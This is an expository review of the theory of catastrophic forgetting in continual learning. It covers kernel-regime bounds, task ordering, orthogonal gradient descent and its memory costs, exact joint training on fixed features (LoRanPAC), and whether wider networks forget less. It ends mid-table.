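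Training on a correctly labelled example can increase a model's error, as a linear model with two features shows. The first feature is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. If the weights are off by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the mean squared error is $9\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$. Suppose earlier training has left the first weight correct and the second too high by 1, so the error is 1. The next task has one example, with features $(3,1)$. The model's output on it is too high by 1, and the smallest weight change that corrects it subtracts $(0.3,0.1)$. The weights are now off by −0.3 and 0.9. Their squared distance from the correct weights has fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the mean squared error has risen from 1 to $0.81+0.81=1.62$.

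Most of the correction went to the large feature, whose weight was already right. Any of the other three possible examples would have been just as harmful. Two examples, such as $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, would have corrected both weights exactly.

Karakida and Akaho extend the calculation to many tasks with one target. Without label noise and with equal sample sizes, the error never rises from one task to the next. If the first task has many samples and the later ones have few, the error can rise for several tasks before it starts to fall. A practitioner who expects only a few small updates may then do better to skip them.

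They tested these predictions on a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 units, trained on MNIST, and on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained both with cross-entropy to 100% training accuracy on every task. With 500 images per task, the test error of both networks fell from task to task over ten runs, and fell less when they corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels. With 10,000 images in the first task and fewer in the later ones, the error no longer fell steadily. The agreement with the predictions is qualitative, and these experiments tested only the effect of sample size. The thresholds in $\rho$ have support from synthetic data in the kernel regime, but not from image classifiers.

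### Tasks that do not conflict

Taheri and colleagues study sets of tasks that one network can solve. Each task has four noisy clusters in an XOR layout. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin share one label, and the two at right angles to them share the other. The $K$ tasks use perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions. The network has $m$ hidden units with the quadratic activation $t^2/2$, and training takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ on each task.

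Their measure is the rise in an old task's expected loss on new data, which they bound by the sum of two parts:

$$F(w_K)-F(w_k)\;\le\;\underbrace{\hat F(w_K)-\hat F(w_k)}_{\text{training forgetting}}+\underbrace{F(w_K)-\hat F(w_K)}_{\text{delayed generalisation gap}} .$$

Here $F$ is the old task's expected loss, $\hat F$ is its loss on the training samples, and $w_k$ and $w_K$ are the weights just after that task and after the last one. The gap is "delayed" because it compares new data with training data only after the network has gone on to other tasks. On average it is at most of order

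$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta T(K-k+1)}{\sqrt m}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of samples in the old task. A large old task therefore protects itself against this part of forgetting, provided the network is wide enough to keep the exponential small.

The training part depends on the samples in the later tasks. Its bound, a sum of terms for sample size, cluster noise and width, follows from an unusual feature of the setting. The hinge loss has a constant slope until an output reaches 1, and the training is short enough that no output gets there. Each gradient step therefore pushes equally hard whether or not the network already does well. In the infinitely wide limit, and apart from a small random initial output, the trained network computes

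$$f(x)=\eta T\,x^\top(A_1+\dots+A_K)\,x,\qquad A_j=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where the sum for $A_j$ runs over the samples of task $j$. Because the tasks simply add up, their order makes no difference to the final network. Forgetting of an old task is just the contribution of the later matrices to its outputs.

The required sample size comes from comparing that contribution with the useful signal. The cluster centres have length $1/\sqrt d$, so an input's own task contributes a signal of about $(1/d)^2=1/d^2$, with the correct sign. A sample from another task contributes a term of size about $1/d$ with an essentially random sign, because the noise in the two inputs overlaps. Averaging $n$ such terms leaves about $1/(d\sqrt n)$, and $K$ tasks together leave about $\sqrt K/(d\sqrt n)$, which is smaller than the signal if $n$ exceeds $d^2K$. The outputs then need $\eta T$ of order $d^2$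 to reach a useful size, which takes about $d^2$ steps at a fixed step size. The error from finite width is about $\eta^2T^2K^2/\sqrt m$, or $d^4K^2/\sqrt m$, which becomes small once $m$ exceeds $d^8K^4$. These estimates ignore logarithmic factors.

More data in later tasks reduces forgetting because it averages out stray overlaps with the old task. Taheri and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a network on 50 images to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, then trained it to distinguish 2 and 3. The first task's loss generally rose less as the number of images in the second task increased from 5 to 500. A small transformer behaved similarly on synthetic data. In a larger one, extra data helped only up to about 250 samples and then made forgetting worse, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

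The number of gradient steps was fixed in these comparisons. In practice, a larger dataset often means longer training, which worsens the bound. The result also does not carry over to conflicting tasks. In Karakida and Akaho's setting with $\rho$ below 1, the network converges to $f_B$ given enough data on B, and its error on A approaches the difference between the targets.

The constant slope also explains why regularisation does so little here. Suppose each step adds $\eta g$ to the weights, where $g$ is the same at every step, and a penalty pulls the weights back towards the previous task's solution by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the distance covered. After $T$ steps the weights have moved

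$$\eta g\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}{\eta\lambda}$$

instead of $\eta gT$. The direction is the same and only the distance is shorter, just as with a smaller step size. With $\eta\lambda=0.01$ and 100 steps, the network goes 63% as far. This argument applies to a penalty that treats all weights alike. It doesn't cover methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which hold some weights more firmly than others.

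The required width is far too large to be practical. In one experiment, Taheri and colleagues trained networks on three tasks in 75 dimensions, for which $d^8K^4$ is about $8\times10^{16}$ hidden units. Their networks had between 100 and 10,000 units, and most of the benefit of width had appeared by 1,000. The bound is a sufficient condition, and the experiments suggest it is much larger than necessary.

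### Long sequences and the order of tasks

Longer sequences are easier to study in linear regression, which also describes the kernel regime. Suppose some weight vector $w^*$ fits every task exactly, which is plausible when the model has many more weights than examples. Training on each task projects the weights onto its solution set, so

$$w_t-w^*=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^*),$$

where $P_t$ is the projection onto the directions that leave the outputs on task $t$ unchanged. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move further from the joint solution. Evron and colleagues showed in 2022 that the model can still forget almost everything.

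Suppose, as a two-dimensional example, that each task has one input of length 1, so its solution set is a line through $w^*$. After the first task, the weights lie on its line at distance 1 from $w^*$. If the second task's line is perpendicular to the first, projecting the weights onto it moves them exactly to $w^*$, which solves both tasks. If nine tasks follow instead, each with its line turned 10° further than the one before, each projection multiplies the distance by only $\cos10°$. After the ninth, the weights are still 0.87 from $w^*$, in a direction perpendicular to the first line, and the squared error on the first task is 0.76 out of a possible 1. With ninety turns of 1°, the error is 0.97.

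Each task is almost identical to the next, and this gradual change keeps the learner from making progress. To raise the average forgetting, and not just the forgetting of the first task, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks near the first and almost perpendicular to the last. After $k$ tasks, the average loss is within order $1/\sqrt k$ of its maximum.

Repeating the tasks rules this out. Consider two tasks at an angle $\theta$ that alternate for $k$ rounds. The forgetting is at most

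$$\tfrac12(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}(1-\cos^2\theta).$$

The first factor is the squared distance still left to $w^*$, and the second is the share of it that shows up as loss on the other task. If the tasks are nearly aligned, the weights approach $w^*$ slowly, but the loss is small because a solution to one task almost solves the other. The product is therefore small after many rounds whatever the angle, and its maximum over all angles falls roughly as $1/(2ek)$, where $e\approx2.718$. The worst angle is 45° after one pass over the two tasks and about 18° after five, so the hardest pairs of tasks are closer to aligned the longer the alternation goes on.

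For more than two tasks, Evron and colleagues compared repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle with choosing a task at random each round. With $K$ tasks and $d$ weights, their bound on forgetting after $k$ rounds is the smaller of $K^2/\sqrt k$ and $K^2(d-r_{\max})/(2k)$ for the cycle, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest rank (number of linearly independent inputs) of any task. For random choice, the bound is $9(d-\bar r)/k$, where $\bar r$ is the average rank, and it does not depend on the number of tasks. Random order also did better in a simulation with 128 tasks designed to make cycling do badly.

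In the kernel regime, however, $d$ is the number of network parameters, so a bound proportional to $d/k$ is uninformative until there are more rounds than parameters. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein et al., 2026) removed this dependence by treating each task as one step of stochastic gradient descent. Let the loss for a task be half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. The gradient of this loss points from the nearest solution to the current weights, and its length equals the distance between them. A gradient step with step size 1 therefore moves the weights to the nearest solution, just as full training on the task would.

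Most earlier results on stochastic gradient descent are for smaller steps or for the average of all the weight vectors along the way. The new proof covers the final weights at step size 1. The table gives the resulting rates and the earlier ones, leaving out constants and a common factor for the scale of the problem.

| Order of tasks | Forgetting is at most about | In the worst case it is at least about |
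|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, each task once | no useful bound | the maximum possible |
| Fixed cycle | $\min\big(K^2/\sqrt k,\;K^2(d-r_{\max})/k,\;K^3/k\big)$ | $K^2/k$ |
| Random, with repeats | $\min\big(1/k^{1/4},\;\sqrt{d-\bar r}/k,\;\sqrt{K\bar r}/k\big)$ | $1/k$ |
| Random, each task once | $\min\big(1/K^{1/4},\;(d-\bar r)/K\big)$ | $1/K$ |

The last row shows that shuffling the tasks is enough to make forgetting vanish in a long sequence, even if no task is repeated. The 2022 results left this open because they considered random orders only with repetition.

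Because of its constants, the dimension-free bound for a shuffled sequence doesn't improve on the trivial limit on the loss until there are about 38,000 tasks. There is also a wide gap between the upper rate $1/k^{1/4}$ and the lower rate $1/k$, which *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) narrowed with a faster dimension-free rate.

The same argument applies to linear classification when one weight vector can separate the classes in every task. If the learner minimises an exponential loss with a very weak penalty for leaving its previous weights, training on a task amounts to projecting those weights onto the set of weight vectors that classify all the task's examples with a margin of at least 1. This set is convex but no longer flat. The earlier bound for random order with repeats was $\exp(-k/(4K\lVert w^*\rVert^2R^2))$, where $R$ measures the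 size of the inputs. This bound eventually falls quickly, but when the margins are small, $\lVert w^*\rVert$ is large and the bound takes a very long time to start falling. The 2026 paper proves a rate of $1/k^{1/4}$, which does not have this delay, and a corresponding rate of $1/K^{1/4}$ when each task appears once.

These results matter for how researchers test continual learning methods. Many benchmarks order their tasks at random, including permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of the digits differently. In the 2026 paper, Evron and colleagues point out that a long random sequence may reduce forgetting even if the method under test does not. They cite an experiment by Lesort and colleagues in which forgetting in deep networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent decreased as more randomly sampled tasks arrived. Real tasks often change gradually, which is closer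 to the slowly turning lines than to a random sequence.

### Which order is best?

The bounds for random and cyclic orders concern loss on the training samples and assume that one solution fits every task. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) drops both restrictions but covers a narrower kind of data. The inputs have independent Gaussian features, each task $i$ has its own true weight vector $w_i^*$, and the model has $p$ weights and $n<p$ samples per task. Error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights, which for these inputs equals the expected error on new, noise-free data. Forgetting is the rise in a task's error since the model learned it, averaged over tasks.

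With Gaussian inputs, a task's samples determine the weights along a random fraction $n/p$ of all directions and leave the remaining fraction $r=1-n/p$ alone. For two tasks without label noise, the expected forgetting is therefore

$$\mathbb E[F]=(1-r)\big(\lVert w_2^*-w_1^*\rVert^2-r\lVert w_1^*\rVert^2\big).$$

Training on the second task adds an error of $\lVert w_2^*-w_1^*\rVert^2$ along the directions that task determines, but removes the error the first task had left there. If both true vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$, training on the second task improves performance on the first when $\rho>\tfrac12+n/2p$. This threshold is close to one half when there are few samples and rises towards 1 as the number of samples grows. Karakida and Akaho's threshold for the old task also approaches 1 as data accumulates, although their calculation uses a general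 kernel.

For longer sequences, Lin and colleagues find that the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks early and next to each other. If one task differs from the rest, it belongs somewhere between second place and the middle. If four or six tasks fall into two equal groups, the best order alternates between them. They also report that forgetting can fall when the first two of four tasks become less alike. Their formula supports this only if the model has fewer than about 2.6 weights per sample, because the relevant coefficient changes sign above that ratio.

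Placing dissimilar tasks next to each other helps because of how forgetting is defined. A small example calculated from the paper's formulas shows this. It has two tasks of type A and two of type B, no noise, and twice as many weights as samples. The true vectors for the two types have length 1 and are 60° apart.

| Order | Average error just after learning each task | Forgetting | Average error at the end |
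|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.375 | 0.208 | 0.531 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.422 | 0.146 | 0.531 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.438 | 0.125 | 0.531 |

The final model is equally good on average in all three orders. Alternation reduces forgetting only because the model does worse on each task when it learns it, so its performance has less room to fall. Someone who cares about the final model should minimise the final error directly. For true vectors of equal length, that means learning the most unusual task first and the most typical one last, since later tasks affect the final weights more. Minimising forgetting instead would not put an odd task out first.

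Lin and colleagues checked the predictions about forgetting by training a convolutional network on MNIST. Each task was to decide whether an image belonged to a given set of digits. Averaged over three runs, forgetting was lowest when the one task unlike the others came in the first half of a sequence of six, and, in a comparison with two groups of two similar tasks, when the groups alternated.

Lin and colleagues also tested the idea that recent tasks matter more. An existing method, TRGP, picks out the old tasks most closely related to the new one and reuses what the network learned from them, giving each the same weight. Giving more weight to the more recent of these tasks raised the final accuracy from 96.34% to 96.75% on permuted MNIST, and from 74.46% to 75.31% on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small photographs into successive tasks.

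## Can a wide network be trained not to forget, and at what cost in memory?

In the kernel regime, training on a new task changes the network's output on an old example only through the part of the weight update that lies along that example's features. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes that part for every example it protects. Bennani and colleagues proved that the outputs on these examples then stay fixed, however many tasks follow. To protect each example, OGD must store a vector with as many entries as the network has parameters.

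### Orthogonal gradient descent

When the learner finishes a task, it picks some of the training examples and computes the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of the output at each one. From each gradient it subtracts the parts that lie along vectors already in memory, scales the remainder to length 1 and stores it. The stored vectors $v$ are therefore perpendicular to one another, and together they span all the protected gradients. On later tasks, the learner computes the gradient $g$ of the loss as usual but takes its step along

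$$\tilde g = g-\sum_v (v\cdot g)\,v .$$

The proof is short. The vector $\tilde g$ is perpendicular to every stored vector, and so to every protected gradient. If the kernel is fixed, the gradient of the output at $x$ is $\phi(x)$ throughout training, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the output on a protected example by $-\eta\,\phi(x)\,\tilde g=0$. Later steps therefore leave this output at the value it had when training on the example's task ended.

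In the two-vector example at 60° with label $-1$ for task B, ordinary training on B moved the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(0.25,-1.30)$. OGD stores A's vector, $(1,0)$, so only the second weight can change while the network learns B. The residual on B is $-1.5$ and B's second feature is 0.866, so the second weight must fall by $1.5/0.866=1.73$. The final weights are $(1,-1.73)$, which give 1 on A and $-1$ on B.

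Protecting the old task makes the new task, B, harder to learn if the two overlap. The part of B's features that training can still use has length $\sin t$, where $t$ is the angle between the tasks, so the error on B shrinks at $\sin^2 t$ times the ordinary rate. At 10° the error shrinks about 33 times more slowly, and the weights must move a distance of 11.4 instead of 2.0. At 0° training can use none of B's features, so the network cannot learn B.

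The theorem covers only the protected examples. Suppose task A also has a test input whose features lie 5° from the stored example, on B's side. At an angle of 60° between the tasks, learning B with OGD lowers the output on this input from 1.00 to 0.85, while ordinary training lowers it to 0.14. Protection is also incomplete in classification. Bennani and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's output, so the outputs for the wrong classes can rise above it.

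### A bound for new data

Bennani and colleagues also bound the final model's expected loss $L_\tau$ on new data from any task $\tau$ in a sequence of $T$ tasks. Let $\kappa_k$ be the kernel with which the network learns task $k$. For ordinary gradient descent this is the usual kernel $\Theta$, and for OGD it is the inner product of the features after projection. Define

$$D_k = r_k^\top\big(\kappa_k(X_k,X_k)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}r_k ,$$

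where $r_k$ is the residual on task $k$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the previous weights. For a loss between 0 and $c$ whose slope is at most $c$, the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

$$L_\tau \le \underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2}{n_\tau}D_\tau}_{\text{penalty}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{k=\tau+1}^{T}H_{k,\tau}}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{C\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\kappa_k)\,D_k}}_{\text{complexity}}+\underbrace{3c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n_\tau}}}_{\text{sampling}} ,$$

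where $n_k$ is the number of samples in task $k$, $C$ is a constant and the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\kappa_k)$ adds up the squared lengths of the task's feature vectors. (The published statement divides the forgetting and sampling terms by the size of the last task's sample, but both concern the sample of task $\tau$.)

The penalty term is the training error that remains because the penalty stops the network from fitting the task exactly. It is zero when $\lambda=0$. The sampling term accounts for the possibility that the training sample is unrepresentative, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

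The forgetting term appears only for ordinary gradient descent. $H_{k,\tau}$ is the squared drift that task $k$ causes in the outputs on task $\tau$'s training inputs. In the two-vector example, it is $0.75^2$. OGD makes $H_{k,\tau}$ zero if the memory holds every training example from every earlier task. The forgetting term needs an extra factor of about the number of later tasks, as does the bound of Doan and colleagues.

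The complexity term measures how large a set of functions the network could have reached. Without a penalty, $D_k$ is the squared distance the weights travel to fit task $k$, which is zero if the network already predicts the task perfectly. Bennani and colleagues point out that the bound therefore depends on task order, because alternating between two dissimilar tasks adds to the sum at every switch, while finishing one before starting the other adds to it only once. Lin and colleagues found that alternating gave the least forgetting, but they measured the loss of performance, whereas this term concerns how well the network generalises.

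Bennani and colleagues conclude that OGD has the tighter bound because it lacks the forgetting term. This does not always follow, since the complexity term also differs between the two methods. Suppose the second task has two examples with perpendicular features of length 1 and residuals of 1. One of them is nearly parallel to a protected example, so projection cuts its kernel value from 1 to 0.01. Without projection, the square root is $\sqrt{2\times2}=2$. With projection, it is $\sqrt{1.01\times101}=10.1$. OGD has removed the forgetting, but it needs a larger weight change, which makes this part of the bound about five times as large.

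### What protection costs

For their MNIST experiments, Bennani and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which has 89,610 parameters. Each stored gradient therefore has 89,610 entries, while the image it was computed from has 784 pixels. At 100 examples per task, the memory holds 1,400 gradients when the network reaches its fifteenth task. These take up about 0.5 GB at four bytes per number, compared with 1.1 MB for the images. For a network with a billion parameters, a single gradient would take up 4 GB.

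Memory limits forced Bennani and colleagues to use smaller networks on harder data. For Split CIFAR-100 they used LeNet, a convolutional network from the 1990s. For CUB200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes, they froze the feature layers of a larger pretrained network and trained only a small classifier on top.

Protection also uses up directions in parameter space. The small MNIST network has 89,610 such directions, and each independent gradient in memory removes one. Two full MNIST tasks together have 120,000 training images, so protecting every image could leave the network unable to learn anything more. The full guarantee therefore needs a network with more parameters than the total number of examples across all tasks.

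### Compressing the stored gradients

Doan and colleagues reduce the memory needed with a variant called PCA-OGD. At the end of a task, it computes the gradients for a larger sample of examples (3,000 in most of their experiments). It then uses principal component analysis to find the $d$ directions that account for most of the gradients' variation, and stores only those. This protects many examples partially rather than a few completely.

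Suppose task A has three examples, with features $(1,0.1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, all with label 1, and the memory has room for one vector. OGD might store the first example. After training on B from the two-vector example, the output on that first example is still 1, but the other two outputs rise to 1.18 and 1.37, for a total squared drift of 0.17. PCA-OGD stores the main direction, $(1,0)$. The outputs become 0.83, 1 and 1.17, for a total squared drift of 0.06.

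This works when a few directions account for most of the variation. In Doan and colleagues' bound on forgetting, PCA-OGD replaces the old task's largest singular value with its $(d+1)$-th, because the first $d$ directions no longer contribute. If the singular values fall quickly, so does the bound as $d$ grows. The table shows what Doan and colleagues measured with 100 stored vectors per task. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits 5° further than the previous one.

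| Benchmark | Variance in 100 directions | Final accuracy, ordinary training | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 86% | 66.1% | 77.4% | 82.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 79% | 56.1% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
| Permuted MNIST | 62% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 81.4% |

On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD with 100 vectors per task did about as well as OGD with 200. Compression gained almost nothing on Permuted MNIST, where the variation is spread over many more directions. After all 15 Permuted MNIST tasks, both methods were also less accurate on the first task than ordinary training, with 46% for OGD and 35% for PCA-OGD, compared with 57%.

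Doan and colleagues also tested a worst case, a linear regression whose inputs spread evenly in all directions, so the top 25 components hold only 26% of the variance. OGD forgot almost nothing, while PCA-OGD's test loss on old tasks changed drastically. The even spread explains why compression has no advantage here, but not why it did so much worse, since no other 25 directions would capture more of the sample's variance.

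Storing one gradient of the average loss per task, instead of many output gradients, would take less memory. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) projects against such loss gradients. With squared loss, however, an example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by its current error, so an example the network fits perfectly contributes nothing. Doan and colleagues point out that this gives the least protection to the tasks the network has learned best.

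### Outdated gradients

OGD never updates the gradients it stores. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, so a step perpendicular to a stored gradient is no longer perpendicular to the current one. To find out how much this matters, Bennani and colleagues devised OGD+, which also keeps a sample of the old inputs and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. The table gives their results for forgetting, measured as the average drop, in percentage points, from the best earlier accuracy on each task.

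| Benchmark | Parameters per training sample | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Fresh gradients cut forgetting by about 40% on Permuted MNIST and by half on Rotated MNIST. The oldest task gained the most, and its accuracy at the end of Permuted MNIST was 73% with OGD+, compared with 33% with OGD. Consistent with this, widening the hidden layers in the paper's other experiments reduced the drop in training accuracy on the stored examples. That drop would be zero if the kernel were fixed.

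On the other two benchmarks, fresh gradients made no difference. Bennani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of parameters per sample, which should keep the kernel more stable. If so, something other than changes in the kernel must have caused the remaining 13 to 21 points of forgetting. The most likely cause is the limited memory, since 100 protected examples are only 4% of a Split CIFAR-100 task.

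Simpler methods often did better. A-GEM, a variant of GEM, compares each update with the gradient of the average loss on stored examples, and projects only if the update would raise that loss. It protects a single direction but recomputes it at every step. In Bennani and colleagues' experiments, it kept 76% accuracy on the first task of both Permuted and Rotated MNIST, more than OGD+. In Doan and colleagues' experiments, it came last on Split CIFAR-100, below even ordinary training, so recomputing the gradient at every step is not enough by itself. Bennani and colleagues also found that ordinary gradient descent with carefully tuned learning-rate decay, batch size and dropout reached 73% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 62% for OGD.

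### Bounds during training

The formulas so far describe a network that has finished training on each task. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning*, follow the expected loss on each task during training. They stay in the kernel regime and describe training as a continuous flow. They bound the loss from above and below because forgetting is a difference between two losses. Showing that the loss on an old task has risen by at most some amount requires an upper bound on the later loss and a lower bound on the earlier one. An upper bound on the earlier loss would not be enough, since that loss could be far below it.

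They find that two quantities control both forgetting and generalisation: the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the steepest slope it can have, and the cross-task kernel, which holds the kernel values between the examples of different tasks. A cruder calculation shows why both matter for forgetting. Suppose the loss changes by at most $G$ times any change in the output. While the network trains on new examples $x_i$ for a time $s$, the output on an old input $x$ moves by at most $\eta sG\sum_i|\Theta(x,x_i)|$. The loss on $x$ therefore rises by at most

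$$\eta\, s\, G^2\sum_i|\Theta(x,x_i)| .$$

The constant $G$ appears twice, once for how much the new examples change the weights and once for how much the old loss changes in response. The drawback of a smaller $G$ is that the network learns the new task more slowly, because the new examples change the weights less.

Zheng and colleagues propose one algorithm for each quantity. They call the first OGD+, the name Bennani and colleagues gave to a somewhat different method. It reduces the cross-task kernel by taking the most recent model's gradients at all samples from earlier tasks and removing their directions from each update. The second, orthogonal penalized gradient descent (OPGD), adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which steers training towards regions where the loss is less steep. Zheng and colleagues report that experiments on several benchmarks agree with their predictions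 and that OPGD is effective.

Both algorithms use all earlier samples, which a continual learner usually no longer has. A learner that still has them could instead train on all the tasks together, so the most important comparison for these methods is with full replay.

### Exact joint training with fixed features

If the features are fixed and the loss is squared error, there is a way to match joint training exactly without storing any examples or their gradients. Joint training with a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ minimises $\sum_i(\phi(x_i)\theta-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ over the examples of all tasks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

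$$(A+\lambda I)\,\theta=b,\qquad A=\sum_i\phi(x_i)^\top\phi(x_i),\qquad b=\sum_i\phi(x_i)^\top y_i .$$

The examples enter only through two sums, the feature covariance $A$ (without subtracting the mean) and the feature-label products $b$. The learner can add each task's contribution as it arrives and then discard the data:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+\phi(X_t)^\top\phi(X_t),\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\phi(X_t)^\top y_t .$$

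The solution is the same for any order of the tasks and any division of the data into tasks. With $p$ features and $q$ outputs, the memory holds $p^2+pq$ numbers, however many tasks or examples there have been. In the two-vector example with no penalty, the sums are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.43\\0.43&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is again $(1,-1.73)$. When two tasks conflict, OGD keeps the old outputs and makes the new task adapt, while this method finds the best compromise between them.

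Recursive least squares is a version that stores the inverse $P=(A+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and updates it directly. For a new example with feature vector $\phi$, the update is

$$P\leftarrow P-\frac{P\phi^\top\phi P}{1+\phi P\phi^\top},$$

which avoids inverting a large matrix each time.

The method is also closely related to regularisation. The total loss on the old tasks is quadratic, so it equals a constant plus $(\theta-\theta_{t-1})^\top(A_{t-1}+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta_{t-1})$. Regularisation methods use a penalty of this form but estimate the matrix. With the exact matrix, the penalty reproduces joint training. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, so it accounts for how much each weight matters but not for interactions between weights.

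Whether the exact method is affordable depends on the number of features, since $A$ has $p^2$ entries.

| Features | Number | Size of $A$ at four bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a frozen pretrained image network | 768 | 2.4 MB |
| Full NTK of the small MNIST network | 89,610 | 32 GB |
| Full NTK of a network with ten million parameters | 10,000,000 | 400 TB |

In the full NTK, every parameter contributes a feature, so even a small network needs a lot of memory. A frozen pretrained network has far fewer features. Because these features are fixed, the linear theory holds exactly, whereas a fixed kernel only approximates a network in training.

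### LoRanPAC

*LoRanPAC* (Peng, Agterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to class-incremental image classification. A frozen image network (a vision transformer) turns each image into 768 features $x$. The method multiplies these by a fixed random matrix and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 100,000 new features $h$. A linear classifier can separate the classes better with $h$ than with $x$, and accuracy rose with the number of new features.

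Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When a new class appears, the learner adds a row of zeros to the accumulated products, which is correct because every old image has a target of 0 for the new class. Each class therefore trains against all the others, including those whose images are gone. Regularisation methods could not make this comparison in class-incremental learning.

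With so many features, an exact fit becomes numerically unstable. The largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between examples were around $10^{11}$ and the smallest around $10^{-5}$, a ratio of $10^{16}$, which is at the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. The solution divides by these eigenvalues, so it greatly magnifies rounding errors in the directions where they are smallest. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, training loss rose sharply and test accuracy fell sharply just as the smallest eigenvalues appeared. An earlier method, RanPAC, controls the problem with a ridge penalty, but its accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

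LoRanPAC discards the weakest directions instead. After each task it keeps the strongest directions as the columns of a matrix $U$ and their singular values in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. When the next task arrives, it places the new features $H_t$ beside the stored $U\Sigma$, computes the singular value decomposition of the combined matrix, and truncates again. The classifier is

$$W_t=J_t\,U\,\Sigma^{-2}\,U^\top,$$

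where $J_t$ holds the accumulated products of labels and features. These products are exact, but $U$ and $\Sigma$ are approximate, because whatever the method discarded after one task is missing from all later calculations. The loss can be very small. Peng and colleagues estimate that if each of 1,000 tasks discards only eigenvalues of about $10^{-5}$, the total is about $10^{-2}$, and the smallest eigenvalue kept can be around $10^5$. They prove that training and test errors stay small if the method truncates a suitable share of the directions, assuming that the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise. In practice, accuracy was near zero without truncation and stable once the method discarded at least 5% of the directions. LoRanPAC beat RanPAC on all their datasets, by the widest margin when classes arrived one at a time over hundreds of tasks.

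LoRanPAC's memory use is bounded but large. The number of directions it keeps grows with the number of images until it reaches a fixed share of the 100,000 features. With 5% truncation and 50,000 images, $U$ has 47,500 columns and takes 19 GB at four bytes per number, and it can grow to 38 GB. The original 768 features of the same images would take only 0.15 GB, and the learner could recompute everything else from them. Storing those features would take less than 38 GB for up to about 12 million images. Below that number, LoRanPAC makes sense mainly when the learner isn't allowed to keep any record of individual examples.

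The frozen network also limits what the method can learn. If a new task depends on a detail that the pretrained features do not capture, a linear classifier on top of them cannot recover it, even after the random expansion, which adds no information about the image. Training the whole network jointly could capture that detail, so matching joint training of the last layer is a weaker result than matching joint training of the whole network.

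## Do real networks behave as the kernel theory says?

Unlike a linear classifier on frozen features, most networks train all their layers, so their features change, and the kernel changes with them. The smallest network in which this happens has one hidden unit and takes two numbers as input:

$$f(x)=\frac{a\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}{\gamma}.$$

Training adjusts $a$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, while $\gamma$ is a constant. Task A has the input $(1,0)$, task B has the input $(0,1)$, and both have the label 1. Suppose training on A ends with $a=1$, $w_1=\gamma$ and $w_2=0$, so the output on A is 1. The kernel value between the two inputs, $w_1w_2/\gamma^2$, is then zero when training on B begins, so the fixed-kernel formula predicts that training on B will not change the output on A.

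But training on B increases $w_2$ and $a$ together, so the output on A, which is $aw_1/\gamma=a$, also increases. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-w_2^2$ equal to 1 and stops when $aw_2=\gamma$. Solving these two equations gives the final output on A.

| $\gamma$ | Output on A after training on B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.88 |

If $\gamma$ is small, the network can fit B with a tiny change in its weights, and the kernel prediction is almost right. The weights must move a long way when $\gamma$ is large, and a kernel value that started at zero becomes positive during training. We don't yet know how far the features of real networks move.

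### Do wider networks forget less?

Features move less in wider networks, so the kernel theory gives a reason to expect less forgetting in them when each task has its own output head. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) trained networks of several widths for five epochs (passes through the data) on each task. They used a version of Rotated MNIST with five tasks, where each task's images are rotated 22.5° further than the last, and Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks of five classes. They measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best earlier accuracy, in percentage points.

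| Benchmark | Width | Accuracy just after learning | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
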